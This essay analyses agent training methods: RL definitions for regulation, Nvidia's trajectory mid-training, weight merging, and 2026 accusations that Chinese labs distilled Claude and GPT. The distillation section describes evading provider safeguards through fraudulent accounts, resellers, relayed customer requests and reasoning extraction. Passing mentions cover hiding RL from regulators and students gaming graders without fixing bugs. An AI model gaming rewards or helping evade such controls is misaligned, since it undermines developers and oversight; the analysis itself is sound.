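Defining RL as training on attempts the model makes during training would include all on-policy distillation. This test is easier to apply to a running system, since live environments and constant sampling are hard to hide, and it is close to how Jiang and colleagues use the term. However, a developer could avoid the rule by collecting all the attempts first and then fine-tuning on the successes, which by Qin and Springenberg's argument is much the same kind of training. The definition could also include training that has little to do with agency. For example, LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026),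 an announcement about a training framework, describes using on-policy distillation with no task reward to shorten a model's reasoning.

A rule based on task outcomes better fits Bengio and colleagues' worry about reward. A filter can also teach a model to satisfy the scorer rather than do the task, because attempts that pass the tests by cheating stay in the training data. Plain distillation can pass on a teacher's tricks, but it doesn't reward the student for finding new ones. The rule would include SWE-smith's filtered recordings and leave out SERA's unfiltered ones, although the two produce similar agents. Applying it also requires knowing how a training run was configured, not just which software was used, because the Miles framework can run a teacher's guidance by itself or combine it with a reward.

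Requiring both conditions would give the narrowest rule, and probably the one closest to what most researchers mean by RL. It would still cover fine-tuning on a model's own successes, but would exclude plain on-policy distillation and therefore the final training stage of a model like DeepSeek-V4.

That omission is serious because DeepSeek's final model learned from specialists trained by RL. Fixing it would require a rule that covers the teachers' training as well as the student's. Such a rule would also cover SERA, even though Ai2 did no RL itself and did not control how Zhipu AI trained the teachers.

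Counting the teachers would also matter for any threshold based on the size of an RL run. SIA-Lab, a joint laboratory of Tsinghua University and ByteDance, used RL on a 1.5B model and then distilled only the change from RL into a 7B student. The student already scored higher than the small model on competition mathematics, 56.7 against 51.3. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50, but distilling only the change raised it above 56.7. Nobody has shown that this works for agents. If it does, a developer could do the RL on a model too small for any regulator to notice and transfer the result to a large one.

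## Nemotron 3.5: agent trajectories before fine-tuning begins

SERA and OpenThinkerAgent started from models that had already finished their general training. A developer can also add trajectories earlier, during mid-training, a large stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning that also uses next-token prediction. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's recipe for this stage and measures what the trajectories contribute to it.

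The recipe was tested on two open models. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Nemotron 3.5 Super has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token.

### Why add another stage

Nemotron models are pretrained mostly on text of up to 8,000 tokens, with longer text introduced only at the end. A whole repository or the commit history of a busy file can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, too long for most of pretraining. SFT can handle long text, but it relies mostly on synthetic data, and Singhal and colleagues want to keep the SFT stage short because a long one seems to reduce what RL can add later. They therefore use mid-training to train the models on hundreds of billions of tokens, in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens.

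Other developers do this too. Zhipu AI mid-trained GLM-5 on about 1.55 trillion tokens, and Cursor's Composer 2 also had a mid-training stage. In experiments with Kimi-Dev, another coding model, a mid-trained model needed far less SFT to reach the same performance on agent tasks. But most technical reports include little detail on how developers chose the data or what effect each part of it had.

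### What goes into the blend

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, with their issues and surrounding code | 40.8% | 216.9 billion |
| Whole repositories | 20.0% | 104.1 billion |
| Agent trajectories | 10.0% | 39.4 billion |
| Commit histories and multi-file edits | 3.0% | 16.0 billion |
| Build and system logs | 1.2% | 6.5 billion |
| Repeated pretraining data | 20.0% | about 2 trillion |
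| Other long-context data | 5.0% | 67.4 billion |

Most of this is a record of people writing software. In a pull-request example, the model sees a description of the repository, a list of its files and some of the code, and learns to write the change that developers made. For the calendar bug, such an example would contain the user's report and the final patch but leave out the search for the right function, the failed test and the second edit, which the trajectories include.

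The dataset contains more than a million trajectories, with about 30 million tool calls, recorded in more than ten harnesses, including OpenHands, Codex and Claude Code. Nvidia saves its best trajectories for SFT and includes the rest in this earlier dataset, along with runs by unnamed older teacher models. The filters remove unfinished runs, endless loops and runs that found the answer in the repository's history. As with SERA, none of the filters Singhal and colleagues describe checks whether the agent solved the task.

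Many of the trajectories are short. In an early snapshot of 859,176 trajectories, 17% had only one model turn, and at least 29% would have been too short to pass the five-turn filter that worked best for OpenThoughts-Agent. About 14% had more than fifty turns.

### Why the environment's replies don't count

As in ordinary SFT, the loss covers only the agent's own text, not the environment's replies, which can run to hundreds of lines. Some researchers also train on the replies, hoping that a model that can predict a command's result will choose better commands. Singhal and colleagues tried both versions on Lightning, with 100 billion tokens of mid-training followed by identical SFT. The model scored 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified when the loss left out the replies and 27.5% when it included them. Both scores are low because the team used an earlier SFT recipe. They ran each version only once,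 but the ten-point gap is far larger than the variation of a point or two they report elsewhere.

They suggest that file dumps and error logs are long and noisy, so learning to predict them takes capacity away from learning the agent's actions. Noise may not be the whole explanation, because the same blend trains the model to predict raw logs and entire repositories, which look much like an environment's output.

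### What the trajectories added

To isolate the effect of the trajectories, the team mid-trained Lightning for 100 billion tokens, once with the full blend and once without trajectories. They then gave both versions, and a third with no mid-training, the same 100 billion tokens of SFT. The SFT used about 430,000 agent trajectories, mostly generated by Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2.

| Mid-training of Lightning | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
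|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without trajectories | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| Full blend | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Mid-training on the natural data alone added less than a point on SWE-bench Verified, a gain that could be due to chance. Including the trajectories added another three points, although they made up only a tenth of the blend. The Terminal-Bench results are less informative because the benchmark has only 89 tasks and the version without trajectories scored unusually low. Each comparison also uses only one training run per version.

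The natural data taught the model skills such as reconstructing a file from its commit history. Adding many such histories to the blend raised Lightning's success rate on this task from 1.3% to 29.8%. But skills like this didn't reliably predict how well the model would work as an agent after SFT.

The experiment doesn't show that the trajectories had to come before SFT, because the team didn't try using the same tokens for a longer SFT run. They report that increasing SFT from 33 billion to 100 billion tokens raised the score of the model without mid-training from 57.1% to 59.7%, and that SFT was close to saturation by then. So more SFT on the same data would probably have added little, but adding the mid-training trajectories to the SFT set might have worked.

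The trajectories made a bigger difference when the model ran in an unfamiliar harness. Averaged over six harnesses, Lightning scored 48.1% on SWE-bench Verified without mid-training, 49.9% after mid-training without trajectories, and 59.8% after mid-training on the full blend. In Codex, the full blend raised the score from 42.1% to 61.1%. SERA, which was trained on one harness, had trouble in another. Training on many harnesses may have prevented this in Lightning, but the team didn't test trajectories from a single harness, so the benefit could also come from having more trajectories.

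A longer training run of 500 billion tokens, starting from a version of Lightning that could already handle long text, raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 60.7% to 64.5%. Most of that gain came in the first 100 billion tokens. The score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages, kept rising and gained seven points.

These gains came with a loss in mathematical ability, which SWE-bench doesn't measure. The team chose a high learning rate for Lightning because lower rates improved it less as an agent. In a test, training on 100 billion tokens at the high rate lowered the base model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 79.7% to 61.7%. At a fifth of that rate, which the team used for Super, Lightning scored 78.8%.

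### The larger model before and after RL

Nvidia mid-trained Super for up to 280 billion tokens and then gave it the same SFT. One of the tests was DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks written from scratch. (It shares its name with an RL-trained coding model that SERA outscored.)

| Mid-training of Super | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 53.9% | 11.7% |
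| 65 billion tokens | 72.5% | 52.4% | 13.5% |
| 280 billion tokens | 74.3% | 51.8% | 15.7% |

The gain on SWE-bench Verified is small, given that scores normally vary by about one point between runs. The DeepSWE result is more convincing because the score rose with each increase in mid-training, and did so again with a shorter SFT run. The SWE-bench Pro score fell by two points, but there was no such drop with the shorter SFT run. The team didn't train a version of Super without trajectories, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from them.

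All the scores so far were measured before any RL on these models. Super reached 74.3% on SWE-bench Verified through next-token prediction, although its SFT teacher, GLM-5.2, was probably trained with RL on agent tasks, as earlier GLM models were.

The released versions were trained differently, according to Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The released Lightning had no mid-training. The released Super was mid-trained on 65.4 billion tokens, followed by SFT and then RL on tasks with checkable answers. Nvidia also used RL to train a separate agent specialist on terminal, software and search tasks, letting each attempt run for up to two hours. It then used on-policy distillation to transfer the skills of this and several other specialists to Super.

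The released Super scored 24.6% on DeepSWE, compared with 13.5% for the experimental version with the same amount of mid-training and no RL. On SWE-bench Verified, using the OpenCode harness, the released model scored 71.1%, compared with 65.8% for the experimental version after only the shorter SFT run. RL may well account for some of these differences. But the released model also had different and broader SFT data, including images, so we can't tell from these scores how much RL contributed.

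The recipe paper includes one direct test of RL, on Lightning. After 20 training steps, the score on SWE-bench Verified went from 61.2% to 60.4% without mid-training and from 63.2% to 63.0% with it. Singhal and colleagues say that 20 steps are too few to measure a gain from RL. They ran the test to see whether the mid-trained model would keep its lead, and it did. They also say that RL struggled to produce clear gains at Lightning's size once SFT had made the model strong, and that RL on Super took too much computation for these experiments.

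### Long fine-tuning and the room left for RL

The worry about long SFT explains why trajectories make up so little of the blend. Singhal and colleagues say they have seen the problem in their own training and cite three other papers that describe it, but they don't publish measurements.

One possible reason is that long SFT makes a model's attempts more alike. On more tasks, the attempts would then all fail or all succeed, which gives RL nothing to learn from. The team also tracked the share of tasks a model solved at least once in three attempts, which they treat as a sign of how much RL could improve it. The 500-billion-token run raised this share from 72.2% to 75.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

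They therefore keep trajectories to 10–15% of the blend. They think mid-training mostly on trajectories would amount to a much longer SFT stage and could do the same harm. The limit is a judgment, since they report no test of other shares and no RL run long enough to show whether it helps.

A tenth of 500 billion tokens is still 50 billion, half as much as the whole SFT run that followed. If the harm depends on the total amount of imitation rather than its share of one stage, limiting the share may not prevent it. Nvidia has already expanded its collection of trajectories to about 90 billion tokens and plans to use more of them, because the trajectories produced most of the gains.

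### AgentFounder, Youtu-LLM and MidTool

Three other projects put agent data into training before SFT, and *MidTool* provides the best evidence on what that data contributes. In it, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to use many kinds of software tools. Their mix of 20.3 billion tokens contains web pages, PDFs, code, exercises that a model wrote from those documents, and agent trajectories (9% of the mix). They gave each version of the 4-billion-parameter model the same SFT and tested it on BFCL, which measures whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments.

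| Mid-training of the 4B model | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 39.5% |
| Documents and code only | 42.3% | – |
| Full mix | 50.3% | 54.2% |

As with Lightning, most of the gain came from the synthetic agent data. The mix without it was only about half the size, but a general-purpose mix of about 20 billion tokens reached only 43.1%, so size probably isn't the main reason. Adding only the trajectories to the documents and code gave 47.6%. On a harder test, helping simulated customers, that version did worse than the model with no mid-training, while the full mix did better.

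RL added about four points after mid-training but nothing without it. The pattern was similar for the 8-billion-parameter model. This supports the idea that mid-training can prepare a model for RL, but it doesn't test whether long SFT does harm.

AgentFounder, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, is a 30-billion-parameter model built for web research. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mid-trained it on about 300 billion tokens in two stages, the second with longer and more carefully chosen text. Recording full trajectories on that scale would have meant paying for an enormous number of web searches, so they had a model write a plan and a first tool call for each question without executing the call. They also reused trajectories left out of earlier training sets, and they list search results from RL runs as a continuing source of data. Mid-training like this can therefore include by-products of RL without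 using RL itself.

AgentFounder scored 39.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, compared with 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research. AgentFounder also had SFT, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of mid-training. But Su and colleagues report that average scores across ten benchmarks rose steadily as they added training data.

*Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a much smaller model from Tencent, with about 2 billion parameters, trained from scratch on roughly 11 trillion tokens. About 200 billion of these, or 2%, were what its developers call agent trajectories. They use the term more broadly than others do, since at least 45 billion of those tokens are mathematics solutions and other reasoning, reorganized into stages such as planning, action and reflection. The mathematics solutions contain no replies from an outside environment. The developers report that the model clearly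 beats others of its size on agent tasks, but those models also differ in their other training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trajectories.

### Trajectories that enter pretraining by accident

All four projects added agent data on purpose. Trajectories could also get into ordinary pretraining data by accident, because researchers publish many of them and developers collect text and code from public sites. Agents may also have written some of the 12.1 million pull requests in Nvidia's blend, and those would show the finished patch but not the steps that led to it.

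Singhal and colleagues say that pretraining data usually contains almost no agent interactions, citing a 2025 description of Nvidia's collection. They give no count, and many of the large public trajectory datasets appeared in 2026, so a regulator can't use their remark to determine how many trajectories are in the training data of a base model trained today.

The published datasets are small compared with a pretraining corpus. If OpenThoughts-Agent's 100,000 trajectories average about 15,000 tokens, as in its experiment on longer attempts, they total 1.5 billion tokens. That is about 0.01% of the general data used for Youtu-LLM and less than 4% of the trajectory data in Nvidia's blend.

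A model would also learn from accidental trajectories under worse conditions. Pretraining usually counts every token in the loss, so the model would have to predict the environment's replies as well as the agent's actions. With sequences of 8,000 tokens, it would see a long trajectory only in pieces. Nvidia's masking experiment suggests that counting the replies makes trajectories less useful. But the experiment had no comparison run without trajectories, so it can't show whether training on them with the replies counted is better or worse than not training on them at all.

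## Moving agent skill between models by adding or merging weights

All the methods so far train a student on text that a teacher either writes or scores. A developer can also move skill between models without any training. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. A developer who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract the old set from the new one and add the difference to a third model. The arithmetic takes seconds. This method has worked on some agent tasks and failed badly on others.

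### The arithmetic, with two weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the difference a task vector:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − base weights

new weights = receiving model's weights + λ · task vector

The number λ sets how strongly the change is applied, and was chosen by testing on held-out data. If the receiving model is the base model and λ is 1, the result is the fine-tuned model.

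In a toy model with only two weights, suppose the base is (2, 5) and training it as an agent changes it to (5, 4), so the task vector is (3, −1). Fine-tuning the same base separately for chat gives (2, 7). Adding the task vector, scaled by λ, to the chat model gives (5, 6) when λ = 1 and (3.5, 6.5) when λ = 0.5. The goal is a model that combines the chat model's conversational ability with the agent's tool use.

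Addition matches weights by position, so the models must have the same architecture. In practice they also need to come from the same base model. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same task with their neurons in a different order, so weights in the same position don't correspond. Models fine-tuned from one base usually keep its order. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) add in *Reasoning Vectors* that points on the straight line between two such models typically perform about as well as the worse of the two, or better. That makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works, because adding the difference between two models to a third gives a point off that line.

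*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) partly explains why adding task vectors can combine skills. It reports that when two task vectors are added to a model, the model's internal features are close to the sum of the features in two models that each have one of the vectors added. According to the paper, it is unclear why summed features should produce both skills.

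*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) notes that transferring weights between different architectures typically requires pruning or corrective training. Another option is to run the two source models alongside the receiving model and add the difference between their predictions to its own at every token, which leaves its weights unchanged.

### How two updates interfere

In the example, training lowered the second weight by 1 for the agent and raised it by 2 for the chat model. Adding these changes gives +1, which matches neither. Averaging the two task vectors, a common way to merge models, weakens the agent's change to the first weight. The chat model left that weight unchanged, so averaging cuts the change from 3 to 1.5. With ten models, nine of which left the weight unchanged, it would be 0.3.

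Merging methods are designed to limit this damage. TIES, a widely used one, drops the smallest changes. Where the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, it keeps only those with the sign that has the larger total. In the example, it would keep +3 for the first weight and +2 for the second, discarding the agent's −1.

Ilharco and colleagues found little interference between task vectors in image classification. Adding the vectors for two tasks kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best combination of all eight kept 91.2%. The researchers suspect the vectors combined so well because they were nearly at right angles to one another. But classifying an image takes only one answer, so errors can't build up as they can over an agent's many steps.

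### Reasoning vectors

Zbeeb and colleagues tested whether they could transfer the gains from one RL run to a model that hadn't gone through it. They used public versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At each size, one donor model was trained with SFT on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and the other with RL on the same problems. They subtracted the SFT donor's weights from the RL donor's and added the difference to Qwen2.5-Instruct, the general chat version.

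| Test | 1.5B, before | With vector | Vector and prompt | 7B, before | With vector | Vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 55.3% | 58.9% | 60.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9% | 57.1% | 59.2% | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| SciQ (science) | 25.6% | 27.1% | 27.2% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| BigBenchHard (logic) | 6.7% | 16.9% | 19.0% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 28.7% |

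The paper emphasizes gains of about five points on GSM8K, but these come from the "vector and prompt" columns, where the modified model was also told to think step by step and the unmodified model wasn't. The vector alone added 2.6 points to the smaller model's score and 3.6 to the larger one's. Each figure is from a single run, and the paper elsewhere gives a different starting score for the smaller model (45.7%), so differences of a point or less mean little. The jump on BigBenchHard may partly reflect answer format, because the starting score of 6.7% is lower than guessing should earn on a mostly multiple-choice set.

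With the prompt, the smaller RL donor scored 46.8% on GSM8K, below the receiving model's score after the transfer. But the donor was less than two points above the unmodified chat model, so the experiment transferred a small improvement.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from RL, because the paper's descriptions fit two possible starting points for the RL donor. If RL started from the SFT donor, subtracting the SFT donor's weights leaves only RL's change. If both donors started from the same checkpoint, the subtraction gives RL's change minus SFT's change. Adding that result would also remove some of what SFT does, which could help by itself. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by subtracting the checkpoint where the donor's RL began.

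Zbeeb and colleagues also subtracted the vector from the smaller chat model, which lowered its GSM8K score to 33.4%. They take this as strong evidence that the vector holds reasoning ability, but a random change of the same size might also have lowered the score, and they report no such control. Ilharco and colleagues did run one in their experiments.

None of these tests involves tools or an environment that responds, so the results say little about agents.

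### Merging three agents trained by RL

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) merges three agents that other groups had trained with RL from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: one that writes code, one that calls functions and one that answers questions about long documents. RL had changed 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, compared with 46.2% for the function-calling agent and 54.3% for the long-document agent. It had changed many weights in only one of the three agents, so averaging the agents would shrink those changes for no benefit.

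Their method, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), averages changes only where two or more agents changed the same weight. It keeps changes made by only one agent in full, and a variant called RAM+ enlarges them by up to 20%. In the two-weight example, RAM would keep the agent's +3 and average the second weight's changes to +0.5. The table averages the four scores that Yuan and colleagues report for each skill.

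| Skill | Base | Donor | Task arithmetic | RAM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 32.3% | 40.7% | 42.1% | 42.8% |
| Function calls | 55.2% | 73.6% | 61.6% | 77.1% |
| Long documents | 58.6% | 78.9% | 71.1% | 79.7% |

Task arithmetic kept about a third of the donor's gain on function calls and 60% of the gain on long documents. RAM+ kept the full gain on both, but it seems to have matched its donors rather than beaten them. Its lead over the function-calling donor comes almost entirely from one test, where the scores are consistent with three more correct answers out of 24. Yuan and colleagues also tried five strengths of enlargement on the same tests, and the one they adopted had the best average.

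The coding result is harder to interpret. The long-document agent scores as high on coding as the coding agent (40.8%), so the merged model could have got its coding skill from either.

Function calling here means writing several correct calls in one reply. This is closer to tool use than solving a mathematics problem is, but the model doesn't have to read a result and decide what to do next.

### Tasks that take many steps

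The losses are larger when the agent has to act over many steps. *ARM* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) merged three agents, each made by SFT of Qwen3-8B on synthetic trajectories. One was trained on customer service for airlines and shops (τ-bench), one on office work across several applications (OfficeBench), and one on online shopping and operating-system tasks. The donor column gives the score of the agent trained for each task.

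| Test | Base | Donor | Plain average | ARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 30.5 | 64.8 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Operating system | 13.2 | 29.2 | 27.1 | 35.4 |
| OfficeBench | 2.9 | 37.5 | 49.8 | 44.9 |
| τ-bench | 32.0 | 43.8 | 19.1 | 28.5 |

The merged model kept almost all of the shopping skill, and its office skill increased, but it was worse at customer service than the base model, which had none of the donors' extra training. The other two donors scored only about 16 on τ-bench, the customer service test, so their training had already damaged this skill, and merging passed the damage on. Only two of the nine merging methods tested beat the base model on τ-bench, both by less than a point, and those two lost nearly all the office skill.

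Feng and colleagues say that a small change in how a model formats its tool calls can cause repeated failures over many turns. Their method, ARM, tries to protect the neurons responsible for that formatting. It builds several merged models and picks the one whose most active neurons best match the donors'. Where that model is still weak, ARM copies in neurons from the relevant donor without overwriting any that matter for the other tasks. ARM averages 44.6 over six tests, slightly above the 44.2 from using the best donor for each test, despite the loss on τ-bench.

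*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) tests whether merging specialist models can replace a single RL run on all the tasks. It uses AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent does everyday digital chores in simulated apps. McClendon trained one Qwen3-8B specialist on the easiest tasks, another on harder ones and a third model on both sets, then merged the two specialists with TIES and with RAM+.

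Of 168 test tasks, the base model completed about 11, the specialists 21 and 23, the merged models 24 and 26, and the jointly trained model 27. The last five totals are too close to rank, and each comes from one training run. On a finer measure, the average share of checks passed per task, the merged models scored below both the better specialist and the jointly trained model. They averaged 0.45 and 0.46, compared with 0.38 and 0.52 for the specialists and 0.54 for the jointly trained model. The merged scores are about midway between the specialists' scores, so averaging the specialists' weight changes may have averaged their ability. McClendon warns against reading too much into this measure because it ranks the models differently from the number of completed tasks.

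The two specialists' task vectors were nearly at right angles here too, with a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. McClendon attributes the tie between merging methods to the lack of conflict for the more sophisticated ones to resolve. However, both specialists had learned to work in the same apps, so this merge was much easier than the one Feng and colleagues attempted.

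In *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained separate agents to search the web, read long documents and query a fixed text collection, using 4,500 trajectories for each. They compared 26 ways of merging the agents with training one model on all the trajectories. The best merging method matched the jointly trained model overall on these research tasks. Merging also better preserved skills that the trajectories didn't cover, while joint training lowered the combined score on a mathematics test and a programming test by between 3.5 and 20.7 points.

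ByteDance used merging to build a product-scale agent that operates computers through their screens, described in *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025). Its developers found that RL on all kinds of tasks at once was unstable and took too much compute, so they trained separate specialists from one checkpoint and merged them by taking a weighted average of their parameters. They report that on tasks needing several skills, the merged model did almost as well as the best specialist in each area.

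### Whether any model gained a skill it lacked

The best evidence that merging can carry a multi-step skill comes from OfficeBench. Two of the three donor models scored 2.9 and 3.9, about the same as the base model's 2.9, yet averaging the weights of all three produced a model that scored 49.8. Adding the other donors' weights therefore gave each weak donor an ability it lacked. But all three were already agents, trained from the same base model on similar data, and they may have needed only the details of the office applications.

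Specialists' skills can also overlap more than you would expect from their labels. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, the document agent scored higher than the web agent on GAIA, a test of web research (68.9% versus 62.1%). A merged model could therefore do well on GAIA without gaining anything from the web agent.

A stricter test is whether the added vector improves on the target's own training. *USA* (2026) merges agents trained by on-policy distillation in different domains, and requires the merged model to beat the one trained on the target domain alone. However, the merge still includes the target's own task vector.

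None of these experiments adds an agent's task vector to a separately fine-tuned model with no agent training and then measures performance on long tasks. Zbeeb and colleagues used that design for mathematics, with a receiving model that was already nearly as good as the donor. For agents, the evidence mostly supports the narrower claim that merging can combine related agents that already have the skills, with losses that are hard to predict.

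With plain addition or averaging, the receiving developer runs no RL and needs no trajectories, so an inspector would find neither there. Some of the better methods use a little data. ARM, for example, ran the models on 1,240 trajectories to identify important neurons, but didn't train on them. In every case somebody had already trained the donor models. Yuan and colleagues used donors trained by RL, and Feng and colleagues used donors trained by imitation. Zbeeb and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves this training to others.

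The need for matching weights also limits which models the method can combine. Distillation can pass skill from a small model to a larger one, but a developer can't simply add their weights together. A developer also can't subtract or average weights it doesn't have, which rules out donors available only through a commercial API.

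## Copying Claude and GPT models through their commercial interfaces

Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of Claude and the GPT models, so other companies can't merge these models into their own. They can still send requests to the models, save the replies and train a student model on them. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese developers of doing this covertly and on a huge scale, largely to copy the models' skill at coding and other agent tasks. The accused companies make several of the leading open-weight models. One of them, Zhipu AI, made the GLM models used as teachers in SERA and OpenThoughts-Agent.

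### The accusations, from February to September 2026

Anthropic gave its first detailed account on February 23, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of making more than 16 million exchanges (apparently each a request and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. MiniMax alone made about 13 million of the exchanges, aimed at agentic coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

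In April, a White House memo also accused mostly China-based actors of extracting capabilities from American models (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Anthropic then accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying Fable, an Anthropic model more capable than the widely used Opus line (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

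Three more accounts followed in September. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a partly different list of seven companies. The table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company in its February and September accounts.

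| Company | February | September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | – | no count |

These figures are all minimums, and they cover periods of very different lengths. Alibaba's figure averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day. It overlaps with the 28.8 million from the earlier accusation, so the two can't be added.

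OpenAI's account, published on September 30, describes a much smaller effort. On two days in late July, more than 4,000 users sent about 16,000 requests that tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot (IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*). OpenAI gave no success rate and said the attempts had not necessarily worked. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, described this as an accusation of wide-scale distillation, which is stronger than those details support.

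### Trajectories, reasoning and grades

A developer can use another company's model as a teacher in at least three ways. The most familiar is to save the teacher's trajectories and fine-tune a student on them, as Yang and colleagues did with Claude's runs for SWE-smith. Normally the developer has to provide tasks and environments for the teacher to work in. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passing off the answers as their own models' work, and keeping copies for training. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and DeepSeek selected customers who were using coding harnesses.

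In a session like that, the customer brings a real task and the agent's commands typically run on the customer's computer, so the developer gets trajectories from real codebases without building a sandbox. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its customers' saved sessions through Claude, and SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors.

Reasoning text is harder to get because Anthropic and OpenAI don't normally show customers everything their models write before answering. But it can be very useful to a copier. SERA's student did no better than the untrained model when its training data left out the teacher's reasoning. Anthropic says Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning and turned the transcripts into SFT data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

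According to Anthropic, DeepSeek instead asked Claude to explain the reasoning behind completed answers. These explanations are reconstructions and may not match the reasoning that led to the answers, but a student model could still learn from them.

The third use is to have the teacher grade the student's own attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude score work against written rubrics, which made Claude a reward model, the part of an RL system that supplies the reward. Suppose the student tries to fix the calendar bug four times and Claude grades the patches 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Subtracting the average grade, 0.5, gives the attempts weights of +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3 in the policy-gradient formula. Training then makes the first attempt more likely and the last two less likely.

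The student learns by ordinary RL, and the text it trains on need not include anything Claude wrote. Grades are also easier to buy, since any capable chat model can return one, whereas on-policy distillation requires the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote.

Training on Claude's grades instead of its trajectories also lets the student go beyond imitation, because it can find solutions Claude wouldn't have produced, provided Claude grades them highly. The student may also learn to get high grades without fixing the bug, which is the usual risk with an imperfect reward.

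A model's skill can come from both distillation and the developer's own RL, as when the developer runs RL on Claude's grades. A teacher can also supply other parts of an RL system. Anthropic says Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, while Alibaba used it to help develop RL environments. This is some of the work that makes RL so expensive for a small team. OpenAI described similar pipelines in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, which said that Chinese developers now combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and "reinforcement-style preference optimisation". Evidence that one of these companies runs RL therefore doesn't show that it developed all of its agent's skill itself.

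Open-weight models could also pass copied skills on to models trained on their output. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes research by an outside team that implicated Kimi models and GLM-5.2 in using American models' hidden reasoning. Nvidia used GLM-5.2 to generate most of the SFT trajectories for its mid-training experiments. If the suspicion is right, some of the skill in those Nvidia models may have come from another American company's model through two rounds of imitation. Anthropic's specific allegations against Zhipu concern the summer of 2026, so they don't show that the older GLM models behind SERA learned from Claude.

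### What the accusers can and can't see

Anthropic and OpenAI have good evidence about the traffic itself. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests also matched the company's public product plans. Such evidence could reliably show who sent the requests, but Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records.

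An outside company has a harder time knowing what happened to the replies, although its logs may sometimes show that too. For example, Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows that Alibaba's transcripts helped train three generations of Qwen. Anthropic's counts may also include work that wasn't distillation, since it says Alibaba used Claude to help with model architecture research too.

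Both companies have a commercial interest in stopping cheaper copies of their products. Anthropic also has a policy interest, because it openly supports restrictions on chip exports to China. It argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on copying American models, so people are wrong to take that progress as evidence that the restrictions have failed. These interests give more reason to doubt Anthropic's explanation of Chinese progress than to doubt the counts.

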